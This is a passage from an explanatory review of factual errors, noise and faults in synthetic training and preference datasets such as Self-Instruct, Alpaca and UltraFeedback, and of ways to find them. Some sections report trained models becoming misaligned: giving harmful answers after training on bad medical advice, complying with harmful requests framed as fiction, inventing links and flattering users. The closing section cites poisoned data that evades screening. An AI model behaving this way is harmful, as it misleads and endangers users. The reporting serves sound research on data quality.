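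Das and colleagues also conclude that human-written data trained better models than model-written data, but their scores are mixed. On the main test, which measured word overlap, the human-written datasets Dolly and Supernatural Instructions scored 0.139 and 0.081, while the model-written datasets Alpaca and Self-Instruct scored 0.121 and 0.051. Supernatural Instructions therefore did worse than Alpaca. On a second test, Alpaca came first with 0.191 and Dolly scored 0.085. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from a reading of the answers to 50 test tasks, in which the models trained on model-written data hallucinated significantly more. Llama 2 is long out of date, so the sizes of these effects are not a guide to current models.

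### A false claim that passed into a model

In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) traced errors from training data into a model's answers. The training data were 2,274 conversations in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro played an adviser to students who wanted to study abroad. Every conversation passed the format checks and none were duplicates, but no step checked the facts. A program had created questions by filling in templates at random, so some were about degrees that don't exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, and Gemini answered as if the degrees were real.

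Hosen had a judge model assess 40 random training answers and compared the doubtful claims with outside sources. Eleven answers (27.5%) contained a clearly false or invented claim. On a looser count, which included less certain errors such as a wrong accreditation body, 16 answers (40%) were faulty. The 95% intervals are wide, at 16% to 43% for the strict count and 26% to 55% for the looser one.

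One training answer stated that foreign students who had lived in Australia for more than 12 months might be eligible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In general they are not, and they must hold private cover as a condition of their visa. Mistral-7B answered a question about this correctly before it was fine-tuned on the conversations, but afterwards its answer was that students become eligible after at least six months. The fine-tuned model had learned the false idea that students qualify by waiting, and it hadn't simply copied the training answer, since it gave a different waiting period.

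Hosen confirmed three other errors that fine-tuning had introduced and found similar ones in the training data, some of them about a different university. Across 50 test questions, the judge preferred the original model's answer 23 times and the fine-tuned model's 9 times, with 18 ties. But the fine-tuned model scored better on automatic measures of similarity to the stored answers, because Gemini had written both those answers and the training data, so a builder who used only these measures would have thought that the training had worked.

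The study has several limits. A single judge model compared the answers and audited the training data, and no person checked its verdicts on the 40 answers. The sample is small. Gemini 1.0 Pro was a weak model by today's standards and wrote without a source page, so 27.5% is not a sensible estimate for a current model that has the page. Hosen also looked for factual errors only in answers that the judge had scored differently, so the four confirmed errors don't give an error rate for either model.

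Hosen acknowledges not having tested whether fine-tuning also made the model worse on subjects where the training answers were right. It may have, because training on true answers can also make a model worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), models recalled facts best after training on just 240 examples, and more training often made them significantly worse. With 1,920 examples, the results depended heavily on how well the model had known the facts beforehand.

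### How much error is too much

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find what share of wrong answers is tolerable in training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or code, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. They conclude that at least half of the data must be correct for a model to perform well consistently.

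That threshold is of little use to a builder. The original GPT-4o already got 96% to 100% of the test questions right, so training could improve almost nothing, and the fine-tuned models rarely matched it. The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data, the range that matters most in practice, describing the harm as dramatic in its abstract but the effect as insignificant in its results section.

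Training a model on harmful advice in one area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then tested the effect of deleting or correcting a quarter or half of the bad answers before training.

| Change to the bad answers | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
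|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers also raised the quality of the model's answers to new medical questions by 17.3 points out of 100, while deleting them raised it by only 4.5. Every version of the model scored within one point of the original on standard medical benchmarks, although the quality of their written answers varied by more than 50 points.

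Half of this training data was deliberately harmful, which makes it very different from a dataset with an occasional wrong date. But the result suggests that when the right answer is on the source page, correcting a faulty pair may be more useful than the usual practice of deleting it, as long as someone checks that the correction hasn't introduced a new error.

### When synthetic data led to fewer invented answers

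Training on generated pairs can also make a model more reliable. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) built a customer-support system that answers questions about a Samsung television from its manual. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either crowdsourced or synthetic data. For the crowdsourced data, people wrote 534 questions and Llama 3 wrote the answers, which a researcher or GPT-4o then cleaned. For the synthetic data, Llama 3 or GPT-4o wrote 416 questions with answers from sections of the manual, and GPT-4o cleaned them.

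Three people then judged each model's answers to 100 new questions.

| Training data | Answers with invented content | Good answers, including justified refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 13 | 75 |
| Crowdsourced questions, cleaned by a researcher | 14 | 69 |
| Crowdsourced questions, cleaned by GPT-4o | 13 | 70 |
| Synthetic pairs from GPT-4o | 9 | 78 |
| Synthetic pairs from Llama 3 | 7 | 82 |
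| Synthetic pairs from Llama 3, plus 100 refusals | 6 | 91 |

To create the refusals, the team replaced the right section of the manual with a random one and had Llama 3 respond. One of the refusals is an apology that the section contains nothing about selecting Dynamic mode. Such refusals are easy to add to any dataset that keeps its source passages.

With only 100 test questions, the difference between 7 and 13 invented answers could easily be chance, but the increase in good answers from 75 to 91 is statistically significant. A model wrote the answers in both kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't show that models write better answers than people. The two kinds of data differed mainly in their questions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text it finds familiar, and the human questions were more varied and less predictable. In a further test, training on a mix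 of the more familiar pairs led to significantly more accurate answers than training on a mix of the less familiar ones.

These results are compatible with Hosen's. The television model always has a section of the manual in its prompt, so it mainly needs to learn to use that section. The study-abroad model has to rely on the facts it learned in training, including any false ones.

### Grounding training text in Wikipedia

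SYNTH uses source pages for the harder task of teaching facts. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company Pleias and its partners generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, mostly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and trained models on this text alone. In the part that teaches facts, a fifth of the examples call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers will learn to always give one.

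The team asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects from the training articles. Another model split the responses into single claims and compared them with the article. If *S* is the number of claims that the article supports and *C* the number that it contradicts, factual precision is

*S* / (*S* + *C*).

The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model reached 79.3%, compared with 65.7% for the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The largest SYNTH model reached 81.7%, slightly below two rival models at 82.6% and 82.9%.

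The formula leaves out claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts, which made up 47% of the 600-million-parameter model's claims. Some of these may be true, but others may be invented. The article supported only 42% of all the model's claims, though this was more than the 31% for Qwen.

When the team asked the largest model about 600 subjects outside its training articles, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. It declined to answer about 67% of them, compared with 20% of the familiar subjects. One rival model, trained on web text, kept a precision of 81% and declined only 7% of the time, probably because it had read about most of the subjects. The refusal examples seem to have worked, but the model still got many facts wrong when it answered about unfamiliar subjects.

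SYNTH is good evidence that a small model can learn facts from text generated from a reliable source. It doesn't show how many errors the training text contained or how much they mattered, because precision was measured on the trained model, not on the text. Nobody trained the same model on a corrected version of the text. The same comparison is missing for Yang's synthetic documents, which improved models despite a known error rate.

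### Why random errors matter less than systematic ones

Suppose the training data contains many answers to one question. A share *q* of them are right, and the rest are spread evenly over *N* different wrong answers. Training pushes a model towards matching these frequencies, so it gives the right answer a probability of *q* and each wrong answer a probability of (1 − *q*)/*N*. The right answer is the most likely one if

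*q* > 1 / (*N* + 1).

A model's best guess is the answer that appears most often in its training data. If four pairs give a lighthouse's height as 31 metres and six others each give a different height, its best guess is 31. If all six give 28, its best guess is 28. The right answer must therefore make up more than half of the data when every error gives the same wrong answer, but anything above 10% is enough when the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers.

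Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models give true statements more probability than their frequency in the training data would predict. Krestnikov trained small models on math problems that each appeared once with the right solution and once with a wrong one, then compared the probability of the right solution with that of all possible wrong ones combined. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

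A model of 86 million parameters trained on data with random errors preferred the right answer in 59.0% of comparisons. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, which shows no preference for the truth. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with about 55% to 57% for random errors and 50% for the consistent rule. Models preferred the false rule's answer to the right one in 72% of comparisons when the rule produced 60% of the solutions in the data, and in 90% when it produced 80%.

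The models were tiny by current standards, and the problems were mostly mathematical. Krestnikov has also withdrawn some earlier claims about the cause, after finding that the usual way of comparing a right answer with one wrong answer exaggerates the effect. But the simple counting alone makes it clear that repeating the same error is more dangerous than making the same number of scattered errors.

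Errors can cancel out only when the same fact appears many times. That is uncommon for obscure subjects, where generated pairs are most useful.

A generator repeats the same patterns throughout a dataset, so its errors also tend to be systematic. Invented facts may be systematic in a less obvious way. A generator might invent a different price for each ferry, but all of these pairs train a model to state a price even when it has no basis for one. That would explain why adding examples of refusals helps.

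*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models that have only been pretrained can reproduce errors in their data, and that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. A developer can correct a popular myth this way because people know about it, but nobody is likely to write a correction for an error about Varn Island.

### Errors in a test set

A test set has the least room for error because each wrong stored answer changes a score. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. If the mistakes affect all models equally, their ranking may stay the same, but a model related to the generator may repeat the generator's mistakes and gain marks for them.

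Here is an example with 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong stored answers.

| | Model A | Model B, related to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the stored answer is right | 930 of 950 | 910 of 950 |
| Right answers where the stored answer is wrong | 48 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong stored answer | 0 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 97.8% | 92.0% |
| Score on the test | 93.0% | 95.0% |

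Model B wins, although it makes almost four times as many mistakes.

*The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) reports measurements from a related task, in which a model lists the facts stated in a text. DocRED, a widely used dataset for this task, left out many true facts, and a corrected version has almost three times as many per document. The share of one model's listed facts that counted as right was 67.5% on the faulty test set and 94.9% on the corrected one, because many right answers were missing from the faulty set and so were marked wrong.

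The model had appeared to find 59.8% of the facts in the documents, but on the corrected test set it found only 29.6%. Its training data had the same gaps as the original test set, so it had learned to leave facts out. The two test sets don't contain exactly the same documents, which may account for some of the difference.

Rogulsky and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the training data for a similar task. When they removed one listed fact from every example that had at least two, the share of facts the trained model found fell from 93.0% to 73.9%. When they instead added details of a kind the model didn't have to list, the share fell by only about 2 points. Errors did far more harm when they concerned what the model was supposed to learn. Likewise, someone training a model to learn dates should worry more about wrong dates than about unnecessary adjectives.

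For a test set, the share of wrong stored answers should be well below the differences the test is meant to detect. Leading models' scores are often only a point or two apart, so even 2% wrong answers can be too many. People can realistically check all of a small test set, since 1,000 pairs take 50 hours at three minutes each.

Nobody has found a generally applicable limit for errors in training data. A builder can instead correct the errors in a few thousand pairs, train one small model on the corrected pairs and another on the originals, and test both on questions with human-verified answers. If the corrections make no noticeable difference, more filtering is probably not worth the effort.

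### Training repeatedly on model output

Errors can build up when each model in a series trains on text generated by the one before it. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of these errors: a limited sample of text misses some of what the previous model could produce, the new model can't represent the data perfectly, and training doesn't find the best version of the model.

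Models trained on generated text lose rare facts first. Suppose one in every 1,000 pages mentions keepers living in a lighthouse. If a model mentions them at the same rate, the chance that none of the 1,000 pages it generates does so is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about them, and neither can its successors. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this loss of rare events along with a general narrowing of a model's behaviour. The decline can be hard to see because, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes, a language model's text may stay fluent while its facts get worse.

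*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes a proof for a simple statistical model in which each generation's data completely replaces the last. After *T* generations, the expected distance from the original data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − exp(−*T*²*d* / (128π*n*)),

where *d* measures the complexity of the data and *n* is the smallest number of samples in any generation. Since *T* is squared, doubling the samples allows only about 1.4 times as many generations before the bound reaches the same level. Larger samples therefore delay the collapse but can't prevent it. Keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, according to the same work.

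*Context Collapse* cites a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. A model can stop improving without collapsing, so this conflicts less with the more hopeful result than it seems to. Both results come from simplified mathematical settings, so neither percentage is a safe limit for a real dataset.

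Experiments with language models can show a much gentler decline. In *SIGMA* (2026), every generation started from the same original model and trained on newly generated text, and the variety of the output fell slightly but steadily over 50 generations. Restarting from the original model stops errors from building up in the model, though they can still build up in the data.

Most question-answer datasets are generated in only one round, and the source pages add information that the generator may not have had. This is an important reason why SYNTH could train useful models on generated text despite the warnings about collapse. Checking the output can also add outside information, and Sheen and Zhou study when checking is enough without new real data.

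A builder can still repeat the process without knowing it, because models wrote some web pages. If a model wrote the Skerrin page from an older model's summary, a new pair can be faithful to the page and still pass on a mistake from two generations earlier. Keeping each page's address and date in the record makes such pages easier to find later. For subjects that haven't changed since chatbots became common, using pages from before then is a simple precaution.

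## How open synthetic datasets set the standard for acceptance

With no agreed limit on errors, developers have mostly justified generated datasets by publishing the data, reading a small sample, admitting that some of the data is wrong, and showing that a model trained on it scores higher. Wang and colleagues did all four for Self-Instruct in 2022. Many later projects have offered similar evidence, but often without one of these steps.

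### Self-Instruct and its 46%

One of the Self-Instruct researchers read 200 random instructions, each with one input (extra material such as a text to summarise) and one output.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input suitable for the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output a correct and acceptable response? | 58% |
| Are all the fields valid? | 54% |

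Of the 200 examples, 92 had at least one fault, and 84 of those had a bad output. Given the sample size, the estimated share of faulty examples in the full dataset is between about 39% and 53%. Because only one person read the examples, nobody can tell how much the result depends on that person's judgment.

On the project's download page, Wang and colleagues warn that 46% of the data points may have problems, and they ask users to be careful and to propose better filters. In the paper, however, they describe the noise as reasonable, arguing that most of the faulty examples are still partly right or in the right format, so a model can learn from them how to follow instructions.

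The results support this argument. The original GPT-3 scored 6.8 on a collection of language tasks, measured by word overlap with the reference answers. After fine-tuning on its own generated data, it scored 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model. The original GPT-3 rarely responded to instructions, so it could learn how to respond even from a wrong answer, as long as it was the right kind of answer.

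But the paper also has evidence that better answers would have helped. Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs and had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite every output. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better in human ratings. By contrast, adding more of the original data beyond about 16,000 instructions brought almost no improvement. The new outputs probably differed in style as well as accuracy, so correcting errors may account for only part of the 10%.

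### Alpaca and its revisions

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method and used the same newer InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, as the generator. The Stanford team produced 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them for less than $100. In blind comparisons by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

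In the announcement, the team gives no error rate for the data but warns that Alpaca often hallucinates, even compared with text-davinci-003. In their example, Alpaca names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. Alpaca could nearly tie with text-davinci-003 in overall quality and still make more false statements, because the comparison used everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, many of which involve few facts.

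According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training a small model on a larger model's answers could make hallucination considerably worse. One likely reason is that those answers draw on facts the small model hasn't learned. It can't learn all of them from a few thousand examples, but it can learn to answer as confidently as if it had.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues document their dataset in *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset* by answering a standard list of questions. They answer "no" when asked whether any information is missing from individual records. But at least one record, which asks for a flow chart of how a web browser works, has an empty output that a search for blank fields would have found in seconds. On errors, they mention only that some instructions may have no good response. They also had no plans to update the data.

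Volunteers then made a corrected version, AlpacaDataCleaned, using simple rules and some manual editing. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 Alpaca records that were missing from the cleaned version, each with the most similar record in it. Three researchers judged the pairs without knowing which record came from which version. They labelled a record faulty only if all three agreed that the other was clearly better, and found 146 faulty records.

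| Type of fault | Records | Example from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 77 | The input field contains "No input required." |
| Needs images, tables or web access | 29 | The task is to summarise a news article, but the input is only a link |
| Wrong fact or arithmetic | 14 | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 is given as 6.4, though the working shown leads to 6.8 |
| Other incorrect output | 13 | The empty flow chart |
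| Missing information | 13 | The task is to write a tweet about an article that isn't there, and the output invents 63 rescued bears |

These counts don't show how common each fault is in Alpaca as a whole, because the sample came from records the volunteers had changed or removed. A simple rule can find every copy of "No input required", but someone has to look up each doubtful fact. The volunteers may therefore have removed most of the noise but left most of the factual errors in the cleaned version.

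In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had GPT-4 write a new answer to each, but they don't report that anyone read a sample. They limited answers to 512 tokens, which could have cut off some of the longer ones. Instructions that have no good answer stayed in the data, and they were carried into a second dataset, for which ChatGPT translated all the instructions into Chinese.

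Crowd workers compared a model trained on GPT-4's answers with Alpaca. For helpfulness, the new model got 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca got 19.74%. For honesty, defined as giving true information and expressing uncertainty where necessary, the most common verdict was a tie, and Alpaca got slightly more votes than the new model. The much stronger generator had made the model more helpful but, as far as these workers could tell, no more honest. The workers may not have checked the facts, so this is weak evidence about truthfulness.

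The three projects used the same method and evaluated their models on the same 252 tasks, which Wang and colleagues wrote to cover practical uses such as email, entertainment and programming. A model can do well on most of these tasks by giving useful, well-organised answers, even if its training data contained many false statements.

### Eight datasets from 2022 to 2026

Later projects vary widely in how much they disclose about their data. The table covers the three datasets above and five from earlier sections. "Not stated" means the developers don't report a figure.

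| Dataset | Size | Generator | Pairs read by people | Error rate disclosed | Main evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (2022) | 82,439 | GPT-3 | 200 | 46% with any fault | Trained model's scores and human ratings |
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,002 | text-davinci-003 | Not stated | Not stated | 90 wins to 89 against the generator |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 answers (2023) | About 52,000 | GPT-4 | Not stated | Not stated | Crowd workers' votes and ratings by GPT-4 |
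| Genie (2024) | 300,000 | Falcon-40B | 100 after filtering | 24% unfaithful | Comparison with training on human-written data |
| WebInstruct (2024) | 10 million | Qwen-72B and Mixtral | 50 | 10% with invented content | Trained model's scores |
| Nemotron-CC pairs (2024) | 499.5 billion tokens | Mistral NeMo | Not stated | Not stated | Trained model's scores |
| NaturalReasoning (2025) | 2.8 million | Llama 3.3 | Not stated | Not stated | Trained model's scores |
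| pdfQA, generated pairs (2026) | 1,982 | GPT-4.1 | 200 | 12% not entirely correct | Human review |

Half of the datasets have no error rate. The other four each define an error differently, so their rates can't be ranked. Self-Instruct has the highest rate partly because its reviewer counted a fault in any field, and partly because GPT-3 was a weak generator. Its developers also disclosed more than many later developers did, and it would be a mistake to prefer a dataset just because nobody has published a high error rate for it.

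The evidence also depends on what the data is for. Because pdfQA introduced a test set, it couldn't cite a model improved by training on the data and had to check the answers. Papers that introduce training data could skip that check and still have a result to publish.

Self-Instruct clearly influenced Alpaca and the GPT-4 version, which reuse its method, its test or both. The other datasets may resemble it simply because reading question-answer pairs is slow, while training a model produces a number that reviewers and users already know how to compare.

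### Public data and higher scores as evidence

Publishing a dataset lets outsiders count and correct its errors, as they did with Alpaca. A private dataset might have just as many errors, but nobody outside the company could find them.

Open review can also improve data before release. Super-Natural Instructions, a collection built from existing datasets, went through public peer review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the versions before and after the last round and found that outputs had changed in 455 of the 1,613 tasks they could download. In 17 of these tasks, their experts agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error.

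When data is meant to teach a model to follow instructions, a higher score is good evidence that the data works. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model on 117 tasks in which about 8% of the examples were faulty, and another on the same tasks with those examples corrected. The first model scored 35.7% for word overlap with the stored answers, and the second scored 35.9%. The first model even gave the right answer to some examples for which it had been trained on a wrong one.

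An average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of question. The training data for T0, an early instruction-tuned model, included a prompt that asked whether two questions meant the same thing and was always paired with an empty output. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave T0 this prompt, it always returned an empty answer. A benchmark would reveal the fault only if it used the same wording.

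Factual errors are even easier to miss, because each one may concern a different fact. Suppose a dataset has a million question-answer pairs, each about a different obscure subject, and 100,000 of the pairs are wrong. A benchmark with 1,000 questions could cover at most 1,000 of those subjects, and probably very few. A model trained on the dataset might learn thousands of false dates and still score higher, because it also learned to answer briefly and stay on topic.

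The gain from a dataset also depends on the model being trained. Almost any set of instructions with roughly suitable answers would have improved the original GPT-3. Comparing a model before and after training on the data shows only whether the data is better than no data.

### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (2023) is a preference dataset, which contains several answers to each question and judgments of which is best. Developers use such data to train reward models or to train a chatbot directly to favour the better answer. GPT-4 rated each answer in UltraFeedback on four qualities (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following), wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score.

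In the published results, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was on average over 6.3 percentage points more accurate than open competitors at predicting people's preferences. Other developers adopted the data, including the team that built the chatbot Zephyr at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) still describes UltraFeedback as a widely used preference dataset.

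Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing data, found the fault when it sorted the answers by overall score and read the ones at the top. Some answers with the maximum score of 10 had extremely negative critiques, according to Argilla's notes for its own model, Notus. On 27 November 2023, an Argilla developer reported the cause on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Answers that had received the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the data with a high score, often 10 (dvsrepo, 2023, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*).

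The company looked for the affected answers as follows:

1. A program took the critique of the highest-scoring answer to each question.
2. A small language model judged whether the critique was positive or negative.
3. The program listed the answers that had a score of 10 and a negative critique.
4. People read some of the listed answers and adjusted the rule.

The search found about 1,800 suspicious answers, most of which needed a new score. It also made mistakes. For example, the small model classified one critique as positive with 99% confidence, although the critique was a complaint that the answer contained no output. Argilla published an estimate of about 2,000 problem examples, roughly 3% of the dataset's 64,000 or so questions.

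The error rate was only 3%, but the errors were concentrated among the answers with the highest scores. After reading a few hundred answers with a score of 10, dvsrepo found that most were described as useless in their critiques. A careful builder who kept only the top-scoring answers would therefore have collected mostly bad ones, while a reviewer checking a random sample of 100 questions would have expected to find only about three errors.

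The proposed fix was to divide the wrong scores by ten. While working on that, Argilla used the average of the four separate ratings instead of the overall score. The company reports that this produced a better model. It also told the Zephyr team, whose training data contained the same faulty scores.

The original results contained a possible sign of the scoring error. Combining UltraFeedback with other open datasets raised accuracy by a further 3.1 points with the overall scores and 4.2 points with the separate ratings. The error may explain part of that difference, though the separate ratings also contain more information. Because training on the overall scores still improved accuracy, the benchmark results gave no reason to look for a fault.

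Argilla later fixed another fault by removing the questions that UltraFeedback had taken from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The corrected version is in Argilla's list of preference datasets on Hugging Face. A model trained on the original could get an inflated score on TruthfulQA, and its developers might have reported that score as evidence that the data made the model more truthful.

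Averaging the ratings fixes the scoring error but can rank a false answer above a true one. A false but helpful answer rated 2 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three qualities averages 4.25, which beats a true answer rated 4 for everything. *Helpful or Safe?* raises a similar concern about turning four ratings into one verdict, since somebody has to decide which quality takes priority when they conflict. A builder who cares most about facts could first discard any answer with a low truthfulness rating and then compare the rest.

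### Dataset cards and lost warnings

A dataset card is published with a dataset and describes how its developers made the data and what is wrong with it. The card is the obvious place to report an error rate, but that warning can easily be left out when someone reuses the data.

Self-Instruct's figure of 46% described text that GPT-3 had written, so it didn't apply to Alpaca, whose data came from a better generator. Nobody published a new figure for Alpaca. Later, torchtune, PyTorch's set of tools for fine-tuning models, made the volunteers' cleaned version available through a function called *alpaca_cleaned_dataset*. The function's documentation describes the data as "the cleaned version" and links to the dataset's page for more details, but doesn't mention remaining errors. A developer can load the data with one line of code without ever opening that page.

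Mixing datasets hides errors in another way. Suppose a builder combines 50,000 pairs, of which 46% are faulty, with 950,000 pairs, of which 2% are faulty. The combined error rate is 4.2%, which may seem acceptable, but more than half of the faulty pairs come from the smaller dataset, which makes up only 5% of the total. The next user can easily remove that dataset only if each pair is labeled with the name of the dataset it came from.

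A useful card gives enough detail for a reader to judge the error rate and notice what nobody checked. Here is an invented entry for a dataset about islands and lighthouses:

> **Known errors.** Two people read 385 randomly chosen pairs from version 1.2, after filtering, and found 23 faulty (6.0%, 95% interval 4.0% to 8.8%). Eleven had details that the source page doesn't support, seven had questions that make sense only with the page in view, and five had wrong figures. We did not check whether the source pages are right. Version 1.1 also contained 8,400 wrong pairs from a ferry website whose timetables our program had garbled.

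In the Alpaca documentation, by contrast, the answer to the question about errors is general and includes no sample or count. A standard list of questions can't make developers measure anything, but a form with fields for the number of pairs read and faults found would at least make it obvious when nobody had checked the data.

Version numbers matter because people other than a dataset's creators often publish corrections in their own copies. Argilla lists three versions of UltraFeedback. The first uses the averaged ratings, the second also leaves out the TruthfulQA questions, and the third keeps every rejected answer instead of picking one at random. Readers of a paper that names only "UltraFeedback" can't tell which faults were in the training data.

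### Finding suspicious records with Donkii

Users can also search a published dataset for errors themselves. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built Donkii, a collection of records with known faults, to test methods for doing this. The best of the four methods they tried uses a small language model that learns from the suspect data:

1. The model trains on the whole dataset, going through it ten times.
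2. At each pass, a program records the probability that the model gives to every token of the stored answer.
3. The program averages these probabilities for each record.
4. People read the records with the lowest averages first.

If *p*<sub>e,l</sub> is the probability of token *l* during pass *e*, and there are *E* passes and *L* tokens, the average is

(1/*E*) Σ<sub>e</sub> (1/*L*) Σ<sub>l</sub> *p*<sub>e,l</sub>.

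A low average means the answer never came to fit what the model learned from the rest of the data. For example, an answer to a different question usually remains improbable under the model.

The table gives the average precision of the resulting order. A score of 100 means that every faulty record comes before every sound one, and a random order scores roughly the percentage of records that are faulty.

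| Data | Faults | Random order | Lowest probability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts | Planted by the researchers | 50.0 | 84.3 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Real | 34.9 | 48.1 |
| Alpaca and its cleaned version | Real | 45.1 | 55.4 |

The method works well on planted faults but only modestly on real ones. In the Alpaca data, it was no better than chance at finding noise (49.8 compared with 48.4), which a text search can often find anyway. It did better on wrong facts and arithmetic (55.7 compared with 29.8), but there were only 14 such records.

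Real faults were easier to find in groups of examples than in single examples. When the researchers combined the scores of all the examples in each task and ranked the tasks, average precision on Super-Natural Instructions was 69.3. Someone with a dataset made from web pages could similarly group examples by website, generator or prompt.

The method is weak on question-answer pairs about facts. A small model whose training data never mentioned the Skerrin Lighthouse will assign about the same probability to 1847 and 1874, so the ranking can't separate the true date from the false one. The method will also tend to flag correct answers about unusual subjects. And if the same mistake appears often enough in the data, the model may learn to assign it a high probability, which would move the faulty records down the list.

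### Goodfire's data debugging

In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of language models, describes a way to predict what a model will learn from preference data before training it. The research behind the tool, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen and colleagues, 2026), starts from the problem that a single score for each answer gives developers little idea of what the data teaches. If people prefer longer, more flattering answers, for example, a model can learn to write them.

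The method looks at the data through the model that is about to train on it:

1. The model reads the answers in the dataset, and researchers record which concepts appear in its internal activity.
2. They work out which concepts the training would encourage and which it would discourage.
3. They trace any unwanted concept back to the groups of examples responsible.
4. They remove or change those examples, or adjust the training.

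Goodfire reports an *R*² of 0.9 between its predictions and what models learned, so the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation. The researchers also tested the method on a planted fault. They added mentions of goblins to some of the answers, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects. Using the method, they found the cause and removed the behavior.

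Most of the examples come from Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the OLMo models. Its developers worked hard to make it good, but Goodfire still found several faults in it.

| Pattern in the preferred answers | Effect on the trained model | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Going along with harmful requests presented as fiction | It complied with more harmful requests | Safety recovered, with a similar gain in general performance |
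| Links in answers about sensitive subjects | It gave many more links, nearly all invented | Fewer invented links, but still more than before training |
| Praise for nonsensical ideas about physics | It flattered people who asked such questions | Only partly successful |

Another group of examples rewarded detailed stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, and the trained model readily wrote such stories. A benchmark is unlikely to test for this, so the example is a good argument for looking at the data as well as the scores.

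The method is much better suited to finding unwanted patterns in a model's output than false facts. It could predict that the model would produce more links, but people had to inspect the links to discover that they were fake. A wrong date in a question-answer pair poses the same problem, because 1874 and 1847 involve the same concepts.

Goodfire sells a platform that includes these methods, so it has an interest in good results. Ai2, the research institute that made Dolci, similarly reports the main finding, that Goodfire traced a loss of safety to individual preference examples. This kind of work depends on how much developers publish. In another project, Goodfire traced a harmful behaviour in the earlier OLMo 2 models to their preference data. Ai2 had released copies of those models from before and after preference training, so the researchers could see at which stage the behaviour appeared.

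### Faults that inspection can miss

These tools and reviews mostly look for accidental faults that are visible in individual records or groups of records, but some harmful data doesn't look faulty. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can become more harmful when someone adds clean data to it.

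Both findings matter to anyone who mixes a downloaded dataset with their own. Besides checking each dataset separately, they have to train a model on the final mixture and test it, including on subjects the new data doesn't cover, because the datasets may have different effects when combined.
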